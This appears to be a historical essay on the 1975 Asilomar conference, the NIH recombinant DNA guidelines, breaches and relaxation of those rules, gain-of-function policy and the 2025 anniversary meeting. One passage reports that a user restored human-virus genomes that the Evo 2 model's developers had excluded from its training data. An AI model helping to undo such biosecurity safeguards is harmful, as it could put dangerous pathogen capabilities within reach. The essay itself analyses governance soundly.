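Fredrickson thinks the talks made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. Participants and later writers widely agree that the evening mattered, but the order of events limits how much it can explain. On Monday morning David Baltimore, another organiser, had already announced that the committee would present guidelines on the last day. The strictest proposals had also been made before Dworkin spoke. The lawyers probably made people more willing to accept rules, without making the rules much stricter.

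The committee wrote its draft overnight. It sorted experiments into four tiers of risk, with stricter containment for each, and left room to loosen or tighten the rules later. When the final session opened at 8:30 on Thursday morning, Berg hoped to avoid formal votes. Brenner forced one by proposing that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over", and nearly everyone agreed. Participants then argued over details, and one man protested that the committee had "prostituted" his working group's statement. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole document. Cohen objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

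Time says the participants "readily accepted" the overnight draft, but the morning was less calm than that suggests. Still, only four or five people voted against it. The known opponents were Cohen, Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. The next day the new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

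### Warnings first, headlines later

Because these events have dates, it is possible to check whether newspapers frightened scientists into acting.

| Date | Scientists | Press |
|---|---|---|
| June 1971 | Pollack telephones Berg | No known coverage |
| January 1973 | First Asilomar meeting, on tumour viruses | Organisers do not seek coverage |
| September 1973 | The Gordon Conference letter appears in *Science* | *Science* reports on laboratory hazards in November |
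| May 1974 | Berg's committee revises its letter | *The New York Times* runs a hopeful story on gene transplants |
| July 1974 | Berg's committee announces the moratorium | The *Guardian* comments on the letter |
| February 1975 | Asilomar meeting and NIH interim rules | Reporters publish nothing until the meeting ends |

The Science History Institute's *Science Interrupted* lists among its sources a *New York Times* article headlined "Gene Transplants Seen Helping Farmers and Doctors". Two months after the article appeared, scientists announced the danger. According to *Time*, newspapers paid "scant attention" until the Asilomar meeting and then "erupted with scare headlines", but Fredrickson remembers the first reports as generally laudatory and respectful. *Time* and Fredrickson may be describing different weeks or different newspapers, and neither gives a count.

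On either account, alarming coverage of the meeting came too late to shape the draft. The sixteen invited reporters had agreed not to file stories until the conference ended, and the NIH committee adopted the interim rules the next day. Public fear could still have influenced the fuller guidelines of 1976.

The reporters' presence may have mattered more than their articles. Berg told Grace that having them there kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else would have to accept. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) interprets the conference as a performance in which scientists took responsibility by talking about it in front of witnesses.

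### Did *The Andromeda Strain* drive events?

Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* came out in 1969, sold about two million copies on its first release and became a film in 1971. Its organism comes from space. In a note of the same title on his website, Crichton traces the idea to a footnote about organisms in the upper atmosphere in a book by the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, so gene splicing did not inspire the plot.

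Berg and Singer wrote two decades after Asilomar that the story's popularity had "fanned" public fear. The National Library of Medicine repeats the point. Grace lists fiction among the factors that seemed to matter, reasoning that people frequently make the claim. None of them cites a letter, survey or newspaper from the period.

In Distillations' *The Andromeda Strain* (2025), a podcast interview, the historian of science Luis Campos says that he found many references to the story in correspondence and minutes. The clearest early example is a 1974 editorial in the journal *BioScience*, published around the time of the moratorium letter. Under the heading "Andromeda Strain", it warned that "appalling dangers to the human race are inherent in this discovery". A scientific journal used the novel's title before the newspapers ran their scare stories, which makes it hard to argue that journalists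 invented the comparison.

Most of the examples Campos gives are later or undated. In a 1976 memo, Stanford's licensing office worried that the public might blame the university if a researcher developed an "Andromeda strain". At an NIH meeting, an unnamed speaker complained that people who talked about the story had access to the media, and called this "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The story also came up in Congress. Reporters irritated Berg by writing as if he had wanted to stop the research, which he thought important and wanted to continue safely. By then the novel was affecting how officials and universities discussed the risks, but the moratorium and the interim rules already existed.

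Campos also makes a stronger claim, that scientists themselves used fiction before Asilomar to imagine what might go wrong. This is plausible and fits the dates, since the film appeared in the same year as Pollack's call. But Pollack's objection concerned a known tumour virus and a common gut bacterium. The working groups' hazards were similarly specific, and Fredrickson's detailed account of the drafting never mentions the novel. That omission proves little, because an NIH director might well have thought a thriller not worth mentioning. A letter or draft from 1971 to 1974 in which a drafter cited the story to defend a restriction would be much better evidence.

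The laboratory in Crichton's story could resemble real ones without scientists having copied the film. NASA had already quarantined astronauts returning from the Moon, and Campos says scientists took ideas for safe laboratories from such procedures. He also places Crichton's plot in the same debate about germs from space.

### The bomb, the war and the fear of legislation

Nuclear weapons are more likely than the novel to have influenced the scientists. Pollack called the state of virus research a "pre-Hiroshima condition", and Fredrickson's references for the remark include an article in *Science* from November 1973, well before the moratorium. According to the Distillations article on Berg, after the 1974 letter he studied Albert Einstein's 1939 warning to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and read the 1967 treaty that restricts weapons in space, looking for a precedent, but did not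 find one.

The influence of the Vietnam War is harder to date. Sheldon Krimsky, whose *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) is one of the main histories of the controversy, argued that campus protest had made scientists think about their responsibility to the public. Mertz had recently been, in her words, a "middle-of-the-road-radical" at MIT, and Baltimore has connected his own actions to the politics of the time. Both descriptions are retrospective, but they fit the record because Mertz's willingness to discuss her doubts about the experiment led to Pollack's call.

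Scientists also had reason to fear government. Since 1966 the NIH had required local boards to approve experiments on patients, and in 1974 the federal government stopped paying for research on human fetuses. In August 1973 Paul Marks, a medical scientist at the Academy, wrote that "unreasonably gloomy predictions" concerned him as much as the hazards did. At Asilomar, Lederberg warned that the working group's recommendations might become legislation. Both men made these statements at the time, so memoirists did not later invent the worry about how outsiders would react.

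The archives and memoirs do not neatly fit the theory that scientists restricted their research to pre-empt legislation. Lederberg argued that strict recommendations, even voluntary ones, could give legislators a model to copy, and he later voted against the final statement. Dworkin warned about lawsuits, which differ from legislation because a liability claim normally needs a victim, whereas an alarmed legislature may act when nothing has gone wrong. A scientist who fears being sued therefore has a reason to care about the real hazard. Nobody has produced evidence that Berg was thinking about Congress when he put off his experiment in 1971.

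It is uncertain how frightened the scientists themselves were. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, says the participants were "terrified" that they might accidentally create diseases. But Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to regard their own experiments as safe and other people's as doubtful. Pollack told an interviewer that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. This tendency helps explain why the first objection came from outside Berg's laboratory, and it is a reason to doubt that each scientist's private fear would have been enough to limit the research.

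### What the organisers left out

With biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, the meeting concentrated on the safety of the new tools. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), described this as a focus "on the means, not the ends". Yet some of those involved had been thinking for years about how the tools might be used. Mertz had worried in 1971 that success might lead to eugenics, and the organiser Richard Roblin had published an essay on gene therapy in humans.

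Berg and Singer reply that the choice was deliberate, because there was too little time and it was premature to debate speculative uses when laboratory safety was urgent. Baltimore and Berg both told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. This is a convincing defence of getting rules written in four days. It is less convincing for weapons, which Berg and Singer do not mention in their reply, because guidelines against accidents would do nothing to stop a government from misusing the technique on purpose.

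Some scientists also objected to the absence of the public. On the third day the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group. The signers, several of them bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, wrote that scientists should not make these decisions without the public and could not regulate the field wisely alone. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had ways to take part. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Berg had invited one signer, the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, but he did not attend.

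Campos told Distillations that the group normally worked with members of the public on issues they already cared about, but wrote to the conference because hardly anyone outside science was yet interested in moving genes around. If he is right, even activists who wanted public involvement saw no mass alarm in February 1975. Scientists gave the first warning about safety and also made the demand for a public voice.

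Krimsky criticised the organisers for how they chose participants, set the limits of discussion and handled dissent, and for an unclear decision process that left out the public. He suggested asking health organisations to nominate experts, inviting papers openly and including environmental and occupational-health groups. Much of the record supports him. Berg chose the guests, and the committee changed its statement again after the vote. According to Krimsky, it also refused to publish one working group's disagreement at length, perhaps because visible division might have encouraged outsiders to take over.

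Some of these criticisms have fair answers. The committee's formal task was to report to the Academy, which did not require it to represent every participant. Krimsky himself admitted that a more open process risked losing control of the issues. Wider expertise might also have led to looser guidelines rather than stricter ones. Anderson, one of the few participants with long experience of dangerous bacteria, thought his colleagues were worrying about hazards "not even known to exist".

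Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, focuses more on the example the Asilomar meeting set than on its guest list. In his view, its legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which may win public acquiescence for a while but ultimately breeds distrust. Berg believed instead that scientists earned trust by raising the danger before anyone accused them. Angry public hearings did follow within two years, but *The New York Times* had already published an article headed "Rejection of Science Worries American Scientists" in April 1970, so Asilomar cannot have caused all the later distrust. Neither Hurlbut nor Berg has a before-and-after measure of trust that would settle the matter.

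### What participants remembered later

The tapes are the best evidence for what people said in the chapel where the conference met. Any speaker could ask for the recorder to be switched off, and nobody did. But the committee wrote its draft at night, outside the recorded sessions, so the evidence for why it included particular clauses comes mostly from notes and memory.

Some memories of Asilomar can be checked. In a later book, Henry Bourne relies on Cohen and Boyer for the claim that the atmosphere there made scientists afraid to speak or vote honestly. Cohen himself protested loudly and voted no, so he at least was not silenced. Quieter people may have felt intimidated, and a tape would not show it. Anderson, who ridiculed the conference in an interview three months afterwards, told Fredrickson in 1990 that he had voted for the statement because he had not had time to consider all the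 issues.

Hindsight is a more general problem. By 1995, scientists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and the organisers Berg and Singer could write that scientists had benefited from their "forthrightness and prudent actions". But in 1977, while Congress was debating whether to regulate his field, Berg called the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter to a senator. When a television interviewer asked whether he would do it again, he said he did not know.

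## The long record: enforcing and relaxing the recombinant DNA guidelines since 1976

The NIH released its guidelines for recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations and anxiety after Asilomar. Most of that period followed the guidelines' release, so public alarm mainly affected rules that scientists had already written.

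### How the guidelines worked

A researcher planning an experiment first had to find out which class it belonged to. The guidelines banned some classes, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. For the rest, they set a minimum level of containment for the laboratory and another for the organism. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes laboratories from level one, for work with organisms considered harmless, to level four, for infectious pathogens.

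The rules for organisms covered both the bacterium and the vector, usually a plasmid, that carried the foreign gene into it. Nobody could use a new vector until the NIH had certified it. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, the physician Robert Cook-Deegan reprints a court's finding that by January 1977 only two plasmids had been certified for work with mammalian DNA.

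Universities did most of the daily supervision. Each had a biosafety committee. The principal investigator on each project was responsible for the staff's safety practices and had to report problems in writing to the committee and to a small NIH office. The university also filed an agreement with the NIH covering the work. If a laboratory broke the rules, the NIH could withhold or end its grants.

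Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations, which would have carried formal legal penalties. He thought scientists would accept guidelines more readily and the NIH could revise them faster. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency could not properly regulate research it was paying for. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, concedes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that separating funding from regulation has theoretical advantages. But he thinks having the NIH do both worked, partly because most of the money for this research was federal.

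The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, because those companies had no grants to lose. Accounts differ on whether companies followed them voluntarily. According to the National Library of Medicine, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to comply. Cook-Deegan says that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Walters recalls the advisory committee reviewing proposals that Genentech and Eli Lilly had submitted voluntarily in 1980 and 1981. Compliance seems to have been voluntary, since companies under compulsion would have had little need to volunteer proposals.

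Nobody has counted the company experiments that broke the guidelines, and no agency was in a position to do so. Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly wrote that the company halted its work until after Asilomar, but he was describing his own employer. The proposals that reached the committee came from firms willing to show their plans, and the committee sometimes considered closing its meetings to protect trade secrets.

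### Cambridge and Congress

The first big public fight was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. The city council began hearings in the summer of 1976, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of local citizens, including the historian Sheldon Krimsky. The board recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond those of the NIH, and the council lifted its moratorium early in 1977. The National Library of Medicine dates the hearings to the summer of 1977, which cannot be right, because Cook-Deegan writes that the moratorium ended a few weeks before a meeting in Washington in March 1977.

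Public alarm in Cambridge delayed some research for a few months, but its more lasting effect was to give the city a role in decisions about research. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee inspected laboratories and reviewed the containment for every proposed experiment, so scientists now answered to the city as well as to their funder. A city can also regulate a laboratory that has no federal grant. The citizens on the review board, given time and access to experts, did not ask for a ban. Cambridge is only one case, and an unusual one because its economy rests on two universities, but it is evidence against the fear that lay people would have stopped the work.

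The threat from Congress was more serious. When protesters at the National Academy of Sciences sang "We shall not be cloned" on 7 March 1977, most observers thought a federal law was inevitable. Cook-Deegan counts two bills already before Congress and fourteen more over the next few years. The first bill on the National Library of Medicine's list came from Fredrickson's own staff and was a modest, temporary measure meant mainly to override local rules like those of Cambridge. More ambitious bills quickly overtook it.

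None of the bills passed. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties while others trusted scientists or deferred to local government. Cook-Deegan lists further reasons. The advisory committee had started work and later added non-scientists. Researchers showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature. Laboratories cloned the genes for insulin and growth hormone, which drew attention to the benefits. Scientists also lobbied hard, led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology.

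These reasons are hard to rank because they all emerged within about two years. The lobbying best fits the suspicious view of self-restraint, that scientists limit themselves to pre-empt stricter rules. Cook-Deegan reports that Fredrickson, the NIH director, thought scientists who disliked the NIH's committee should try the stricter rules Congress had in mind. The prospect of those rules helps explain why scientists in 1977 obeyed guidelines that many of them already thought excessive.

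### The breaches

Berg's claim of universal compliance referred to the moratorium of 1974 and 1975, and Cook-Deegan also knows of no violation in that period. He finds two violations of the guidelines, along with a much-publicised case that turned out not to be a violation.

The first was at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Axel Ullrich was trying to clone the rat insulin gene ahead of several rival groups. In mid-January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. Ullrich heard by telephone that it was "approved" and began using it. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the rat growth hormone gene.

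On 4 February the laboratory learned of the mistake. On 19 March, after the department's chairman, William Rutter, had spoken to the NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then cloned the gene again with another plasmid, pMB9, which the NIH certified in April. Test results that came in by May showed that the forbidden plasmid, pBR322, was very safe. The rule had led Ullrich to replace it with one that Cook-Deegan calls technically inferior and less safe. The NIH certified pBR322 in July.

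The public first learned of the breach on 30 September, when the journalist Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) repeated the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. In 1995 a federal trial judge, ruling in a patent suit between the university and Eli Lilly, concluded instead that the researchers had gone on using pBR322 for weeks after 4 February, had kept the purified DNA, and had published results from it as if they came from pMB9. Walter Gilbert, who had led a rival group in the insulin race, was an expert witness on the last point. The university appealed, and the case was still before the appeal court when Cook-Deegan wrote, so the findings were one court's unsettled view. Both sides accepted that the breach had happened and had begun by accident.

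The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action, although the Senate held hearings that November. Cook-Deegan thinks if the news had come out in the spring, when Congress was drafting bills, it might have led to a law.

The false alarm, at Harvard, had more serious consequences. Charles Thomas sat on the committee that developed the guidelines and called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary". An environmental group found through a freedom-of-information request that the NIH had no agreement on file for his experiments. The NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months during the investigation. Investigators eventually concluded that his laboratory had always followed the rules. Cook-Deegan calls the affair a bureaucratic tangle for which the NIH, Harvard and Thomas shared responsibility.

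Martin Cline's case was more serious and, unlike the other two, deliberate. Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by adding a working gene to patients' bone marrow cells. UCLA's ethics board had been considering the plan for fourteen months, and all four of its outside experts thought it was premature. In July 1980 he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy, and the board rejected his plan the day after he finished.

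Cline had promised to cut up the DNA first, so that it would not count as recombinant and the biosafety committee would have no authority over the experiment. Cook-Deegan considers this plan arguably more dangerous than using the DNA whole, and less likely to help anyone. Cline used recombinant DNA anyway and told both patients that he had not. When an NIH ethicist telephoned him about the rumours, he denied having done the experiments at all. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October.

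Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new funding applications. Cook-Deegan calls the punishment fair and thinks the damage to Cline's reputation was the heaviest part. Most of the punishment was for breaking the rules protecting patients, which he violated far more seriously than the DNA guidelines. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it looks of how the NIH would have treated a violation of the DNA guidelines alone.

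The norm was still holding in 1980, in the sense that scientists treated a breach as wrong. Even the UCSF case suggests this, since people do not usually hide conduct that their peers would accept. But enforcement was poor. Each case became public through rumour, a journalist or a campaign group, and the NIH's deputy director had already known about the UCSF case for months. The biosafety committee there learned of the plasmid from a technician. The two known breaches in the first few years are therefore a minimum. The lack of other recorded cases is weak evidence that none occurred, particularly for small errors of paperwork and timing, which the NIH's "desperately understaffed" office was unlikely to catch.

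### How the rules loosened

The 1976 guidelines allowed for amendment, but Walters writes that they lacked a clear process for it, so proposals to revise them could look like proposals to break them. He thinks that Joseph Califano, an activist health secretary, and members of Congress who seemed ready to create a new agency may also have slowed the revision. By the beginning of 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough.

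The main steps came over about four years.

- In December 1978 the NIH issued revised guidelines, which took effect in January. They eased containment for experiments with *E. coli*, set out how future revisions would work, and moved much of the interpretation and enforcement to researchers' own institutions. Califano had meanwhile insisted on adding lay members to the advisory committee, with a former congressman, Ray Thornton, in the chair.
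- In January 1980 the NIH let most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, known as K-12, go ahead at the lowest level of containment.
- In 1980 and 1981 some scientists proposed abolishing the committee and turning what remained of the guidelines into a voluntary code. Several of them had organised Asilomar. Fredrickson and Thornton refused, but they relaxed the rules further.
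- By about 1982, in Walters's judgement, the committee had essentially finished the task that Asilomar foresaw for it, and local institutions handled the few controls that were left.

Public fear seems to have kept the strict rules in place for a year or two after the people who wrote them wanted them gone. Walters estimates that the whole process, from Asilomar onwards, delayed the research by two or three years at most.

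### Relaxation on evidence, or capture?

The case that evidence led to the relaxation starts with a meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Many of the participants, unlike most of those at Asilomar, were specialists in infectious disease. They concluded that inserting pieces of DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. NIH virologists then tested the risk directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* and found that the bacteria did not infect mice. Further evidence came from the tests of pBR322, the demonstrations that genes move between bacteria in nature, and a growing number of experiments without harm. Johnson thought that better advice from experts on infection and more practical experience "led inevitably" to looser rules around the world.

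Susan Wright disputes that "inevitably" in *Molecular Politics* (1994), a history of American and British policy based on interviews and dozens of archival collections. She argues that considerable scientific uncertainty lasted throughout the period, so no particular policy followed from the data. She explains governments' choice to deregulate in terms of power: elite researchers wanted their freedom back, a new biotechnology industry wanted to get products to market, and governments worried about losing that market to other countries. Participants at Asilomar had already defined the problem as a technical one for biologists. Later discussion narrowed further, to whether a weak laboratory strain could start an epidemic, which left less room for questions about laboratory workers, other organisms or deliberate misuse.

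Britain is her most useful comparison. Its advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory staff, and British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. After that, pressure to deregulate and fear of foreign competition overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies converged again. Walters also notes that industrial countries relaxed their rules roughly in parallel, but he treats this as a sensible response to experience. The convergence doesn't show whose explanation is right, because the findings from Falmouth and the worry about competitors spread across the Atlantic at about the same time.

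A third possibility, which neither side emphasizes, is that scientists kept strict rules partly to hold off Congress and had less reason to keep them once the bills had stalled. The first real easing came about eighteen months after Falmouth, as the threat of legislation was fading.

More precise facts could separate these accounts.

The most useful evidence would be a list of every rule change with the finding, if any, that came before it. The January 1979 change fits the evidence well because it applied mainly to *E. coli*, the organism tested. If the NIH later relaxed the rules for other organisms, or for the huge cultures that manufacturers need, based only on tests of K-12, Wright has a good case for those changes. Minutes and letters showing which companies asked for what, and how often they got it, would show whether the regulated parties worked for the result, as Carpenter and Moss's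 definition of capture requires. Halvorson's campaign shows that scientists lobbied against a law, not that they bent the guidelines themselves.

It would also help to know which risk studies the NIH turned down, because people could reasonably distrust an agency that stopped studying the risks once it had a reassuring answer, even if that answer was true.

The National Library of Medicine says that the research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident in three decades. That is strong evidence that the fears of 1974 were excessive, and it makes it difficult to argue that deregulation defeated the rules' original purpose. But officials in 1980 didn't have that evidence, and an industry can get its way even on a question where it is right, so the later record doesn't settle why the rules were relaxed as neatly as defenders of the scientists suppose. On the present record, the NIH seems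 to have eased the rules for K-12 because of evidence. Wright's explanation may apply to how fast and how far it relaxed the rest. The strongest evidence against outright capture is that leading scientists asked for a voluntary code in 1981 and didn't get it.

### After 1982: new work for an old committee

The advisory committee survived by turning to a new subject, gene therapy. Cline's experiments had made it a public issue, and in June 1980 the leaders of the main American Protestant, Catholic and Jewish bodies had written to President Carter that "no government agency or committee" was exercising adequate oversight of genetic engineering. By 1985 a working group under Walters had drawn up more than a hundred questions for anyone proposing to put genes into patients. The committee had considered 149 such proposals by the end of 1996.

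In 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, arguing that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviewed the same gene therapy trials. Opponents replied that the committee met in public, while the FDA reviewed trials in private. The committee survived but shrank from 25 members to 15. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's review of gene therapy trials, renamed it, and gave it a general brief on emerging technologies.

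The guidelines remain in force, and NIH has sometimes tightened them. In April 2024, NIH (2024) added containment requirements for organisms with gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, local biosafety committees have had to post their minutes on public websites. These new duties, added about fifty years after the guidelines began, show that the norm has not simply decayed, though both came from officials and neither public alarm nor a new accident prompted them.

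A much bigger change is now under way. NIH (2025) announced a review of its biosafety rules, and in August 2026 the agency published a draft policy that would replace the guidelines entirely, with comments open until 19 October. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the aim is to cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". A comparison from NIH (2026) shows whether individual rules would become stricter or looser.

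| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, including some plant research | Biomedical laboratory work with any human biohazard, including unmodified germs; modified plants drop out |
| Approving low-risk work | Only the full committee may do it | One or a few members may do it for listed classes |
| Lowering containment | The NIH must agree | The NIH must agree only to first requests for the two most dangerous groups of agents |
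| Minor accidents | Any overt exposure at level two goes to the NIH at once | Those needing only first aid stay with the institution |
| Public access to accident reports | On request | On the institution's website |

The draft extends the rules to natural pathogens, which were always the better-established danger, and relaxes them for the kind of experiment that caused the alarm in 1974. Both changes are roughly in line with fifty years of experience. The draft also leaves more decisions to local committees, although at UCSF the heads of the laboratory did not report the breach to their committee. Posting accident reports might make up for this, if outsiders read them.

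The policy still doesn't cover companies that take no money from the NIH. An institution that takes any NIH money must apply the policy to all its research of this kind, whoever pays for it. The NIH is asking the public how to encourage those outside the policy to comply voluntarily.

### Asilomar again, fifty years later

In February 2025, about 300 people attended a three-day anniversary meeting at Asilomar, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". They did not vote on a joint statement. Over the next three months, participants drafted short appeals, called entreaties, and the organisers published each one endorsed by at least 10% of attendees. Twenty-seven qualified, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

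The agenda was much wider than in 1975. One entreaty condemns biological weapons, which Rice University says the first meeting left out because a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with them. Another proposes ways to judge the risk of releasing engineered organisms outdoors, since farmers already use modified bacteria on millions of acres. A third concerns AI tools for biology. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people from its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put them back and posted the result online.

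The low threshold let unpopular ideas through and spared everyone the rushed bargaining of 1975. But an entreaty can count as accepted even if nine-tenths of the participants oppose it or say nothing. The NIH committee turned the 1975 statement into interim rules the day after the conference, whereas no funder backs any of the twenty-seven entreaties in that way.

Kosmehl (2025), in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, describes a meeting where participants showed little interest in restraint. She attended for Save Our Seeds, a group critical of genetic engineering, and found most participants less worried about safety than about the public's lack of trust in biotechnology. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed". Discussions of risk focused on "bad actors" elsewhere, except for mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). On the last day, participants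 suggested removing the word "safety" from the name of a proposed scale for environmental releases, because it should also reflect the benefits.

Kosmehl's account is that of one campaigner, and the entreaties on weapons and environmental release show that at least some of those present wanted limits. She is most persuasive when she points out that scientists in 1975 regulated themselves to keep the government out, whereas in 2025 they expected little regulation from Washington. The theory that scientists restrain themselves to pre-empt regulation predicts weak restraint under those conditions. Kosmehl had hoped that scientists would use the opportunity to regulate themselves more strictly, but she reports that they did not.

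## Case comparisons: pathogen experiments and human embryos

The limits on pathogen experiments and on human embryo research have had nearly opposite histories. The US government issued new rules for experiments on dangerous pathogens in 2012, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026, and over that period virologists lost control of the rules. Britain still limits the growth of human embryos in the laboratory to the 14 days that a committee proposed in 1984, and for three decades scientists made little effort to change this.

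### Bird flu and the pause of 2012

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an infectious agent in ways that make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. They do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. Critics fear that an accident, or someone copying a published method, could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

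In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference that his laboratory had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half the people known to have caught it. The NIH had helped fund both projects.

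As with recombinant DNA, the alarm began among scientists. Fouchier told *Science* that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not force the journals to comply. *The New York Times* followed in January with an editorial headed "An Engineered Doomsday".

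On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, which eventually lasted a year. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments discuss it. Unlike the signers of the 1974 letter, who stopped before doing the experiments that worried them, the virologists had already done theirs, so the pause delayed only the follow-up. No violations are known, though many of the people capable of doing the experiments had signed the announcement.

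Meanwhile, the researchers won the dispute over publication. In March 2012 the advisory board read revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June. Before Fouchier's paper appeared, the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence to send the manuscript abroad, claiming the power to stop a paper that journals were willing to print. It granted the licence.

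When the signers ended the pause in January 2013, they said it had served its purpose because several governments had decided on what conditions the work could continue. They did not claim that the altered viruses had turned out to be less dangerous. A moratorium meant to last until rules are written can properly end once they exist, even without new evidence about the danger. Researchers with US funding still had to wait until the US government had set its own conditions.

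The timing fits the theory of pre-emption, since the pause began a month after the advisory board's request and ten weeks before the US government published its first general policy on research that others could misuse. If the virologists hoped to keep the decisions for themselves, they succeeded only briefly.

Steven Soderbergh's pandemic film *Contagion* may not have contributed to the alarm, even though it opened in American cinemas in the same month as Fouchier's talk. Its virus passes from a bat to a pig to a person, with no laboratory involved. That plot fits the virologists' argument for doing the research better than their critics' argument against it. Neither the researchers' announcement of the pause nor the government's latest policy mentions any film.

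### From a voluntary pause to a federal ban

The effect of accidents is easier to trace than that of films. In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In July, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House halted new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, citing the accidents as a reason. It asked privately funded researchers to join the pause.

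None of those accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. Extending the concern to such experiments looks like the social amplification that Kasperson and colleagues described, but it was also reasonable, because if staff at well-equipped government laboratories could lose track of smallpox, people elsewhere could make mistakes with an altered flu virus. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 continue, so officials could still sort the work by risk.

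In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The White House issued guidance on reviewing that research in January 2017, and in December the NIH lifted the pause. After that, proposals to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen went to a health department panel, which weighed risks against benefits in private.

That change came closer than any other in this field to relaxing limits on the basis of evidence, but the evidence was weaker than it had been for recombinant DNA. In the 1970s NIH virologists could test the feared hazard on mice, but nobody can ethically test whether a flu virus that spreads among ferrets would also spread among people. Estimates of the danger therefore depend on models and records of past accidents, which sceptics on either side can reject.

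The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that a May 2024 policy merged the rules for research that others could misuse with those for enhanced pandemic pathogens. COGR, a universities' association, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review and puts substantial new burdens on researchers. Universities had still prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace it.

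The argument about the origin of COVID-19 entered the rules through that order. The pandemic began in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money, and people have disputed ever since whether the virus escaped from it. The White House warned in *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that unrestricted gain-of-function research could cause "widespread mortality", and blamed the previous administration for lax oversight. The trade publication Fierce Biotech, in *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*, accused the president of using that theory to rationalise the order. "Unsupported" is too strong, since American intelligence agencies are divided and the CIA judged in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. Still,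 the order shows that a fear narrative can change a rule while its central claim is in doubt.

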